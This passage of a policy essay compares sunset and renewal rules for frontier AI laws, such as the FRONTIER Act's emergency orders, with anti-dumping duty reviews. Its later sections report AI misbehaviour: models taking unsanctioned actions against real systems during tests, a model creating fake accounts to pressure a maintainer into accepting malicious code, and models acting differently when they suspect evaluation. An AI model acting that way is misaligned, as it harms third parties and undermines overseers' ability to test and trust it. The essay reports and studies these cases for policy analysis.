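Preemption stops states from enforcing a law but does not repeal it. If the whole package lapsed, California could enforce SB 53 again, and developers there would return from federal duties to state ones. Developers in a state with no such law would have no frontier-specific duties. If Congress renewed the preemption but not the duties, developers would be free of both sets of rules, while if it renewed the duties but not the preemption, they would face both. Giving all the parts the same expiry date makes the default fairly balanced, although Congress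 could still vote to renew some parts and not others.

This is a bare sunset, so Congress could renew the package without making any finding about the risk of catastrophe. The June draft would also have reauthorized the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which includes an information-sharing law that also has a sunset. Congress has repeatedly let that law lapse or extended it in temporary funding bills.

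Utah's AI Policy Act of 2024, which deals with consumer protection and regulatory experiments rather than catastrophic risk, was due to be repealed on 1 May 2025. Before that date, legislators extended the law to July 2027 and, in the same session, narrowed the rules on when businesses must tell customers that they are dealing with AI. Utah's rules were much less contested than federal preemption, however, so Congress might not manage to extend and revise a law before its deadline.

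### When the exemption expires

Some proposals set a time limit on exemptions from a rule rather than on the rule itself. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations that hinder them. A waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it for up to ten years in total.

A company with a temporary waiver from a rule would have to act to keep it, and the government could restore the rule by doing nothing. An anti-dumping duty, by contrast, lapses if nobody acts, which benefits the exporters. A waiver could also help regulators judge whether a rule is outdated. For example, a driverless-truck company could ask for a waiver from the rule on warning triangles, and regulators could watch what happened on the road for two years. Trade officials renewing a duty seldom have such direct evidence.

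The SANDBOX Act remains a bill. For frontier AI, the method would work only for rules whose absence does limited harm. Regulators could count and compare any accidents caused by two years without warning triangles, but the same period without a safeguard against biological weapons might pass without incident even if the safeguard mattered a great deal.

### The FRONTIER Act drops the general sunset

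On 23 July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives introduced a narrower bill. They had developed it as part of the June framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925.

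The July bill has no general expiry date. Its ban on new state obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports would be permanent, as would the federal duties that replaced them. Instead of the three-year deadline, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has several review clauses. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks at least once a year. Large developers would also have to review their own frameworks annually and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days.

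The Under Secretary would review the coverage thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending on AI development at least every two years, and publish the reasons for keeping or changing them. The Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, which would exempt models and companies that had become ordinary. Congress would have to amend the law to cover a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

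The bill's rule for auditors is stronger than a review clause, because it requires the Under Secretary to revoke an auditor's licence on finding that new technology has made the auditor's methods obsolete. The licence continues by default until the Under Secretary makes that finding.

### Emergency orders that need a fresh finding

Section 8 of the bill contains the closest match to an anti-dumping sunset review. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines imminent as "present or impending" and defines the scale of a catastrophe by deaths, injuries or property damage.

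The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before the order, the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. An independent auditor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours, so the Secretary would not have to rely on the developer to report the risk.

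Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March that requires a developer to take its model offline. The order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April, unless something ends it sooner. The developer has ten days to ask for an expedited hearing. If it asks on 11 March, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports it.

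To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. The final order must include a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, officials must apply them to the model and attach the results. In the example, a final order issued on 14 April would lapse 90 days later, on 13 July.

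The Secretary could renew a suspension order for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals. Each renewal would need a new finding, made before the old order lapses and "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". Keeping a model suspended for five years would take about twenty findings, whereas a trade authority can renew a duty for five years with one set of findings.

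Section 8's requirement of current facts is stricter than American trade practice, in which Commerce normally reuses old dumping margins. The Secretary could not simply reuse a test result from March to justify an order in July. If the developer had strengthened its safeguards since March, the new finding would have to take that into account.

The wording only partly resolves one difficulty of sunset reviews. For a renewal, the Secretary must find that the restricted activity "presents" an imminent catastrophic risk. But a model that nobody is using may present no such risk, just as an exporter shut out of a market cannot dump there. The clause on ending an order early is better on this point, because under it the Secretary must lift a restriction if the activity "would not present an imminent catastrophic risk if the order were rescinded". Together, the two clauses suggest that the Secretary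 should consider what would happen without the order, as trade officials must. Using the second wording for renewals as well would remove the doubt.

### One official, and a strict deadline

In American trade reviews, the ITC can end an order that Commerce would keep, and its decisions account for nearly all the contested orders that ended. Section 8 has no counterpart to the ITC. The Secretary of Commerce would impose the order, decide the developer's challenge or pick the officer who hears it, and make every renewal finding. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could act against that advice.

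The hearing, with its burden of proof, is available only for a provisional order. After a renewal, a developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside if the Secretary had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully. The order would normally stay in force during the case. A developer could also ask the Secretary to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary could summarily reject a repeat request that cited no new facts. The duty to justify the order is therefore weaker at each renewal than at the start, even though renewal should depend on whether the danger remains.

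That might produce near-automatic renewals, as at Commerce, but there are reasons to expect fewer. A developer with a suspended product has far more to gain from contesting the order than a foreign valve maker with a small share of the American market, and the developer holds the model that everyone needs to test. The Secretary would also have to publish every final order and renewal, with redactions for secrets and security, and notify Congress within three days. Congress would receive a list twice a year of the orders issued, renewed, rescinded and lapsed. Researchers could count the results much as Moore did for trade, although they would probably have very few cases.

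Delay can end an order, whereas an anti-dumping duty stays in force until its review ends. Under section 8, if the developer asks for a hearing and the Secretary has not decided by day 45, the provisional order lapses and the Secretary cannot issue a final one. Renewal findings must also come before the deadline. This protects developers from orders that continue only because officials are busy, but it exposes the public to lapses that nobody has judged safe.

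The bill also makes such a lapse hard to repair. Suppose the Secretary misses the 13 July deadline through an oversight and the model is as dangerous as before. A new final order would need a provisional order already in force, but the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts were materially different from those behind the first. Section 8 would be the only legal means for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

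On a plain reading, an administrative mistake could end the government's power over a model whose danger had not changed. New test results might count as different facts, and a court might be lenient in an emergency. The drafters presumably wanted to prevent a Secretary from issuing one 45-day order after another without ever making a full finding. The bill could prevent that and still let the Secretary start again after a final order had lapsed by accident. Anti-dumping law has no similar bar, so producers can apply for a new duty whenever they have the evidence.

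### The export-control order of June 2026

In June 2026, before the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after researchers found that users could bypass the models' safeguards. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.

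The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Such a letter requires no vote in Congress or public hearing, and it has no statutory expiry date, so the requirement lasts until the department withdraws or changes it. When the department used the same method for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, it told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely. Three months later, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. The department could grant them without first finding that the original risk had passed.

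Export licences normally expire after four years. As in the SANDBOX Act, the permission is temporary but the restriction is not. If the letter to Anthropic had been an order under section 8, Commerce would have had to give written reasons and review the safeguards every 90 days. An improved safeguard could then have ended the restriction by law, whereas under the export rules Commerce decides whether it makes a difference.

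The FRONTIER Act would not necessarily have covered the letter. Section 8 is exclusive only for actions based in whole or substantial part on an imminent catastrophic risk. A time limit on one power can push officials towards another that has none. In this case, they could argue that they were acting on a different ground, such as concern about foreign access to a powerful technology, and keep using export controls with no deadline.

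President Trump's executive order of 2 June, issued in the same month as the letter, was less strict than the letter. It created a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments and, as Mills reports, explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. The government's practice has since moved closer to an approval system. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a new Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

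### The bills of late 2026

That Senate bill, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, is one of three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI now before Congress. The others are a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

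Trahan published a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The revision keeps independent auditors and the power to block a model. It drops the preemption of stronger state laws, which would have lasted three years under the June draft and was permanent in July. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

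Hashim and colleagues describe the three bills as differing mainly in who tests the models and what the government can require. They mention no expiry date for any of the bills and no time limit on a blocking order. The July version's limits of 45 and 90 days are therefore the only detailed model of conditional expiry in this group of proposals, and the comparison gives no basis for assuming that they also apply to the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act.

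The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, given the pace of AI. A rule that starts late can be outdated before it applies to anyone, which a sunset review cannot correct.

These bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text without making a finding, and nobody has to explain why a bill was not reintroduced.

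The table sets the AI measures beside an anti-dumping duty. The measures marked as bills or discussion drafts are only proposals.

| Measure | Status | Term | Test for renewal | Who must act, and what happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-dumping duty | Law | 5 years | Dumping and injury likely to continue or recur | Trade authorities must renew it, or it ends |
| EU AI Act | Law | None | None; periodic reviews | EU legislators must amend it, or it continues |
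| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Law (New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027) | None | None | A legislature must repeal them, or they continue |
| European Commission's delegated powers under the AI Act | Law | 5 years | None | Parliament or the Council must object, or they continue |
| Export-licence letter to Anthropic | Executive action | No statutory term | None | Commerce must withdraw or change it, or it continues |
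| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | 3 years | None; an ordinary vote | Congress must reauthorize it, or it ends |
| SANDBOX Act waiver | Bill | 2 years, up to 10 in all | Renewal of the waiver | The company must seek renewal, or the regulation applies again |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Bill, July 2026 version | Up to 45 days | Not renewable on the same facts | The Secretary must issue a final order, or the restriction ends |
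| FRONTIER Act, final order | Bill, July 2026 version | 90 days | New finding of imminent catastrophic risk on current facts | The Secretary must renew it, or it ends |
| FRONTIER Act, other duties and preemption | Bill, July 2026 version | None | None; periodic reviews of some rules | Congress must repeal them, or they continue |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | None reported | None reported | Congress must first pass it |
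| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | None reported; most measures start after 18 months | None reported | Congress must first pass it |

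## What an injury finding would mean for frontier AI

A legislature that borrowed the renewal test from anti-dumping law would need a substitute for each part of the test, because a frontier AI rule isn't aimed at dumping and doesn't protect an industry. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines "catastrophic risk", which could take the place of injury, although the drafters wrote the definition for other purposes.

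### A counterpart for each part

| Part of the test | Anti-dumping duty | Frontier AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Exporters sell below normal value | Developers release or use dangerous models without adequate safeguards |
| Victim | The domestic industry | The public |
| Harm | Material injury | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
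| Forecast | Dumping and injury would probably continue or recur without the duty | Developers would drop the safeguards without the rule, and a catastrophe would become likelier |

The reviewer has to forecast what developers would do without the rule, a step that is easy to overlook. Suppose a rule requires developers to block requests for help with biological weapons. If every developer would go on blocking them anyway, the rule changes nothing and can lapse, just as an anti-dumping duty should end if the exporters would now charge a fair price without it.

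AI companies' voluntary policies are mixed evidence of how they would behave if a rule lapsed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Nathan Calvin, a critic of the AI company Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive. Calvin pointed out that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow or stop development on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and answered that the company had very strong biological safeguards and had accepted the commercial cost. A reviewer could cite the abandoned commitment as a reason to keep a rule, and the safeguards Anthropic kept despite their cost as a reason to drop it.

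Domestic producers are a known group, and their accounts show whether they have recovered. A catastrophe could hit anyone, so no such accounts exist. The nearest substitute is how well society could withstand the attack or accident. If hospitals, power companies and software firms had strengthened their defences enough, a rule against AI-assisted attacks could end while the models were still dangerous, just as a duty can end once producers can withstand renewed dumping.

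Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the harm must be a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things. The first is giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The second is carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, either a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

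Material injury is the total of many lost sales over several years, but harm under the FRONTIER Act has to come from one incident. A million separate frauds costing $2,000 each would cause $2 billion of damage and might still not count, unless a court treated them all as one incident. A collapse in share prices would not count either, because the bill excludes lost equity value from its definition of property.

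The two laws are closer on causation. Trade investigators must not blame imports for losses with other causes, and the bill similarly excludes information that people could find in substantially similar form without an AI model. But the model only has to "materially contribute" to the harm, so other causes could contribute more. A developer also could not invoke the exclusion by showing that a rival's model gives the same answer, because it covers only sources other than foundation models.

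The outcome of every review could depend on whether the legislature requires a finding that a *catastrophe* would be likely without the rule, or only that a *catastrophic risk* would be. Injury is something that happens to an industry, whereas "catastrophic risk" is already a probability, which the bill defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" of the deaths or damage. If the law required a likely catastrophe, nearly every rule would end, because reviewers could hardly ever make that finding. If it required a likely catastrophic risk, they could almost always make the finding and nearly every rule would continue, because the bill does not specify how large a risk has to be before it is material.

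The word "recur" is also awkward for a rule meant to prevent a first catastrophe, because none has happened yet. The closest equivalent in trade is a duty based on a threat of injury, but even then investigators have actual imports to examine.

### Harms that happen often enough to count

The trade test can work much as it does for steel when the harm that people blame on AI is common. Suppose a rule requires developers to stop their models from running automated extortion campaigns, and police recorded 4,000 cases in the year before the rule but now record about 1,000 a year. Chance would typically move a count of 1,000 independent cases by only about 32 a year (the square root of 1,000), so it does not explain the drop.

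The reviewer still has to find out whether the rule changed the total amount of extortion. Extortionists may have moved to models that the rule does not cover, in which case the total would not have fallen. They may also have lost interest, in which case ending the rule would do no harm. The number of attempts that the covered models refuse would help distinguish these explanations. If developers still block 3,000 attempts a year, people still want to use the models for extortion, and the cases would probably return if the rule ended. Blocked attempts are similar evidence to a steelmaker's idle mills, which suggest that its exports would rise if the duty ended.

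The legislature could define material injury as, say, 500 extra cases a year, and "likely" could keep its trade-law meaning of "probable". If the reviewer was wrong, that would be clear from the case count within months.

### A 2 percent chance each year

Suppose a rule reduces the chance of a rare catastrophe from 2 percent a year to 0.5 percent. These numbers are invented, and no reviewer would know the real ones so exactly.

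Without the rule, the chance of five years with no catastrophe is 0.98 to the fifth power, or 90.4 percent, which leaves a 9.6 percent chance of at least one. With the rule, the same calculation gives a 2.5 percent chance of at least one. The rule therefore removes 7.1 percentage points of risk, about three-quarters of the total.

If the risk of a catastrophe without the rule is 2 percent a year, the risk over five years is 9.6 percent. A reviewer who had to find a catastrophe more likely than not would let the rule lapse unless the annual risk exceeded 12.9 percent. Even over the 25 years that Finke considers for a treaty on AI limits, a risk of 2 percent a year would add up to only about 40 percent, and it would take 34 years to pass 50 percent.

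That doesn't make the rule worth keeping. If the catastrophe did exactly $1 billion of damage, the bill's threshold, then reducing the risk by 7.1 percentage points would be worth about $71 million over five years, and a rule that cost developers and their customers $500 million would cost far more than it was worth. At $100 billion of damage, the same reduction would be worth about $7 billion. The result of the more-likely-than-not test is the same in both cases because the size of the harm isn't part of the test.

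### What five quiet years prove

Five years without a catastrophe would only slightly strengthen the case that a rule works. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.5 percent if the rule works and 2 percent if it has no effect. The probability of five quiet years is then 97.5 percent if the rule works and 90.4 percent if it doesn't, so those years multiply the odds that it works by 97.5/90.4, or 1.08. Someone who started at 50 percent confidence in the rule should move to about 52 percent, and would need about 72 quiet years to reach 75 percent.

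Even this flatters the evidence, because it assumes the danger is real. The reviewer should also consider the possibility that no catastrophe was ever going to happen, with or without the rule, which predicts quiet years with certainty. Give each possibility a one-third chance at the start, and see what five quiet years do:

| Possibility | Before | After five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real and the rule works | 33.3% | 33.9% |
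| The danger is real and the rule is useless | 33.3% | 31.4% |
| There was never any danger | 33.3% | 34.7% |

The view that the rule was unnecessary from the start gains the most, but all three changes are too small to base a decision on.

Reviewers would learn more from a catastrophe than from five years without one. If the danger is known to be real, one or more catastrophes in that period would cut the odds that the rule works to about a quarter of what they were. Trade officials also learn much more from a measure's failure than from its success, but they can tolerate learning this way because a failed duty costs only some sales.

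### Weighing the two mistakes

A reviewer can err by keeping a needless rule or by dropping a needed one. Let C be the loss from the first error and L the loss from the second, both measured over the next term. Let q be the probability that the rule is needed, which in the example means that it cuts the yearly chance from 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

If the reviewer renews, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − q) × C, because the renewal is a mistake only if the rule is needless. If the reviewer lets the rule lapse, the expected cost is q × L. Renewal is better when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × C, which rearranges to:

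q > C / (C + L)

When the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent and the test is the same as the trade test. Equal harm is a defensible assumption for a duty on valves. A needless duty raises the price of valves for every buyer, while after a mistaken lapse valve makers lose some sales until they win a new case, and neither is obviously worse. When L is nine times C, the threshold falls to 10 percent.

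Here, q is the probability that the rule is needed, not the probability of a catastrophe. A reviewer could be 80 percent sure that a rule is cutting the danger by three-quarters and still think a catastrophe unlikely with or without the rule.

Suppose the rule costs $1 billion over five years, so C is $1 billion. L is the expected damage the rule would have prevented, minus the $1 billion saved by dropping it. For simplicity, we assume at most one catastrophe in those five years.

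| Damage from one catastrophe | Expected damage prevented if the rule is needed | Renew if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.07 billion | Never |
| $20 billion | $1.4 billion | 70% |
| $100 billion | $7.1 billion | 14% |
| $1 trillion | $71 billion | 1.4% |

In the first row, the rule costs more than it could save, so it would not be justified even if it were certain to work. In the second row, the reviewer needs to be more confident than the trade test requires.

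The FRONTIER Act, a bill drafted by American legislators, contains a similar test for a different decision. Licensed auditors would judge whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. An auditor could therefore fail a model over an improbable catastrophe if the damage would be great enough. The definition applies this test to models and does not extend it to whether a rule should continue.

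### Could such a test justify any rule?

The obvious objection is that L has no upper limit. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one expert's estimate of the worst case. Suppose a reviewer values each of eight billion lives at $10 million. Human extinction would then cost $80 quadrillion, and a rule that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $80 billion. The reviewer should renew a $1 billion rule if there is at least a 1.25 percent chance that it has this effect. For almost any AI safety rule, nobody could show that the chance was lower, so reviewers would keep renewing these rules and the expiry date would have little effect.

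L depends on what the rule does as well as on the size of the catastrophe. A requirement to file a form that nobody reads prevents no harm, however severe the catastrophe it is meant to address. The reviewer should have to say how the rule reduces the danger and by how much, and give evidence for both.

Large stakes can also count against a rule. Delaying a new model might leave in place software flaws that the model would have found, or move work to a less careful developer. If the rule has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and the same chance of causing it, the two cancel and only the $1 billion cost is left. To use the enormous number, the reviewer needs evidence about whether the rule raises or lowers the risk, and the objection is that this evidence is missing.

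The legislature could limit the reviewer's freedom further by fixing the threshold in law at, say, 10 percent, and naming the catastrophe that reviewers must consider, such as an attack that kills 1,000 people. Naming the catastrophe would prevent anyone from winning an argument by imagining something worse, but it would undervalue a rule meant solely to prevent something worse. The legislature could also require reviewers to compare the rule with cheaper ones. If a rule costing $200 million would remove nearly as much risk as one costing $1 billion, the reviewer should ask whether removing the small remainder is worth the extra $800 million, and usually it would not be.

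The WTO's Appellate Body required both that recurrence be probable and that this conclusion be reasoned from positive evidence. A legislature could also set a lower threshold for q and keep the same standard of evidence. A reviewer might then report a 15 percent chance that the rule is needed and cite the tests that support an estimate of 15 percent rather than 1 percent.

These replies deal with careless versions of the test, but not with honest disagreement. Where evidence is thin, one competent reviewer may put q at 5 percent and another at 30, on either side of a 14 percent threshold, much as the commissioners' forecasts were split in the hot-rolled steel case. Both reviewers would agree under the more-likely-than-not test, but only because the rule would end regardless of whose estimate was right.

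### Near misses as evidence

For *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts about the ways people oversee AI systems: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A reviewer deciding on a renewal today could use all three to help estimate these probabilities.

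Incidents look the most promising because they might be frequent enough to count even when the harm itself is rare. Suppose developers without a rule would have 20 serious near misses a year, and one in a thousand would become a catastrophe. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then about 2 percent. If the rule cuts near misses to five a year, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. Those are the figures from the earlier example, but now the reviewer could compare about 25 incidents over five years with the 100 expected without the rule, without waiting for a catastrophe.

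The FRONTIER Act would produce such reports. Its "critical safety incidents" include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says developers who broke the reporting rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

In a near miss last July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test at AISI and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) called this a serious incident, but it caused no real-world harm, so it would not count under the injury standard. Whether it would count as a critical safety incident depends on what "loss of control" includes, which the bill's definitions do not settle.

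According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs (21 percent). This rate doesn't estimate how often the model would do so outside the test, because AISI had deliberately given it internet access and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off.

The number of recorded incidents depends on how hard people look. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, but missed some. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it found a fourth incident from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then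 scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A reviewer who stopped collecting evidence at the end of July would have counted three of these incidents instead of four. A new rule that made every developer search this carefully could raise the recorded number of incidents while the true number fell.

People also disagree about what caused the incidents. In the four Anthropic cases, someone had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic told Congress that the error explained the incidents better than bad goals in the model did, and later walked back that claim, by Calvin's account in Mowshowitz. If the error caused the incidents, a rule on test security would be enough, but if the model's goals did, they support a rule on training or release.

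AISI's own investigation casts doubt on the innocent explanation of its July case. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated reruns of the situation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

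The weakest part of a near-miss estimate is the assumed one-in-a-thousand chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe. Nobody has measured that rate for incidents like AISI's, and a rule might prevent the minor incidents without preventing the dangerous ones.

### Tests that models recognise

Evaluators can test directly whether a safeguard matters by switching off a model's safeguards, as AISI did, and comparing its behavior with the safeguards on. This gives model evaluations an advantage over trade evidence, since trade officials can't experimentally remove a duty to see what an exporter would charge. But evaluations can't show whether developers would keep a safeguard if the law stopped requiring it.

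The tests can themselves be dangerous, as AISI discovered in July. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and could resume most of its testing only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A renewal deadline in September would have come before most testing resumed.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that the company's best task-based tests of whether AI could automate research had saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for the results to separate them. The company had also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a classifier that filters dangerous requests. By the arithmetic above, eleven months without an incident would reveal even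 less about the effect of removing part of a safeguard than five years without one.

A harder problem is that models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In the technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

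A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes behaviour, and there is some sign that it does. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

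How much a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test could determine how much a clean result tells a reviewer. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in half of all test scenarios and a safe one in 5 percent. If the scenarios are independent, the safe model is about 600 times more likely to produce ten clean results in a row. Now suppose the dangerous model suspects a test 96 percent of the time and then behaves exactly like the safe one. The safe model is then only 1.2 times more likely to produce ten clean results. This is the worst case, because a model may suspect a test without changing its behavior. Still, a reviewer who doesn't know which case applies can't tell whether ten clean results are very strong evidence of safety or almost none.

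Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in reruns of the July test, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

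### What outside auditors have been able to conclude

An auditor can check a developer's account of its own models, and METR has done this several times for Anthropic. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but they based that judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

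Under a more-likely-than-not test, that review would be enough to end a rule, because a low risk is well below 50 percent. But the reviewers' reason for thinking the risk low gives little support to ending a rule for five years, because capabilities grow. METR found the next month that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A forecast of steelmaking capacity in 2031 is likely to be much more accurate than a forecast of AI capabilities that year.

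Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it did not and removed nothing. METR's auditors saw far more for their November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. A reviewer with only the public version would therefore have METR's conclusions without the main evidence for them. Seeing the redacted evidence would not have removed the doubt either, because much of it had several plausible readings and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

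Audits can catch errors. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for the risk from AI that automates research. Anthropic's August report rated that risk "low". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider can also compare developers, which a reviewer of an industry-wide rule would need to do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

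"Low" is not precise enough for a renewal decision, though, because an auditor could reasonably use it for an annual risk of either 2 percent or 0.2 percent. The rule in the earlier example costs $1 billion over five years and removes three-quarters of the risk of a $100 billion catastrophe. If the risk without the rule is 2 percent a year, the rule prevents about $7 billion of expected damage and the reviewer should renew it. If the risk is 0.2 percent, the rule prevents about $750 million, less than it costs, and the reviewer should let it lapse.

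## Who gains from renewal and who gains from lapse

Reviewers can weigh only the evidence they are given or can legally demand. In an anti-dumping review, much of that evidence comes from producers who want to keep the duty. In a review of a frontier AI rule, most of the evidence would come from the companies the rule restricts, while the people it protects would have little reason to submit any.

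### Why producers file and others stay away

If four domestic valve makers each earned an extra $5 million a year because of a duty, renewing it for five years would be worth $25 million to each of them. If lawyers charged $500,000 to defend the duty, any one of the makers could pay the whole bill and still gain $24.5 million. In the steel nails review, a single producer did defend the orders. The valve makers would also have their own accounts at hand as evidence.

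Valve buyers may lose more than the valve makers gain. If 100,000 buyers each pay an extra $300 a year, the duty costs them $30 million a year and brings the makers $20 million. But no buyer will hire a trade lawyer to save $1,500 over five years, and in an American review the legal fees would be wasted because the renewal test doesn't count buyers' costs.

Foreign exporters have more at stake than the buyers, but a win by one exporter benefits them all. Suppose ten exporters would each earn another $300,000 a year without the duty, or $1.5 million over five years. If fighting the review costs $1 million and has a one-in-four chance of success, the ten together stand to gain $3.75 million on average, well above the cost. But an exporter that pays for it alone spends $1 million for an average gain of $375,000, while nine competitors benefit for free. This may partly explain why exporters respond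 so rarely, and why Commerce expedited nine in ten of the contested reviews that Moore counted.

Given these incentives, American law reasonably ends a duty when no producer defends it. The producers are few, they know their own business and they have a lot to gain. If none of them files even a short notice, the duty probably isn't helping them much.

### Five developers and 300 million people

If no one defended an AI rule at its review, that would be much weaker evidence that the rule was unneeded than the same silence in an anti-dumping review, because the people who would lose most from the AI rule's lapse are not the ones with the evidence and the money.

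| | Anti-dumping duty | Frontier AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | A few domestic producers | The public |
| Whom it restricts | Foreign exporters, many of whom stay away | A few large developers, who would certainly take part |
| Who holds the evidence | Producers on injury, exporters on prices | Mostly developers |
| Likely bias in the evidence | Towards renewal | Towards lapse |

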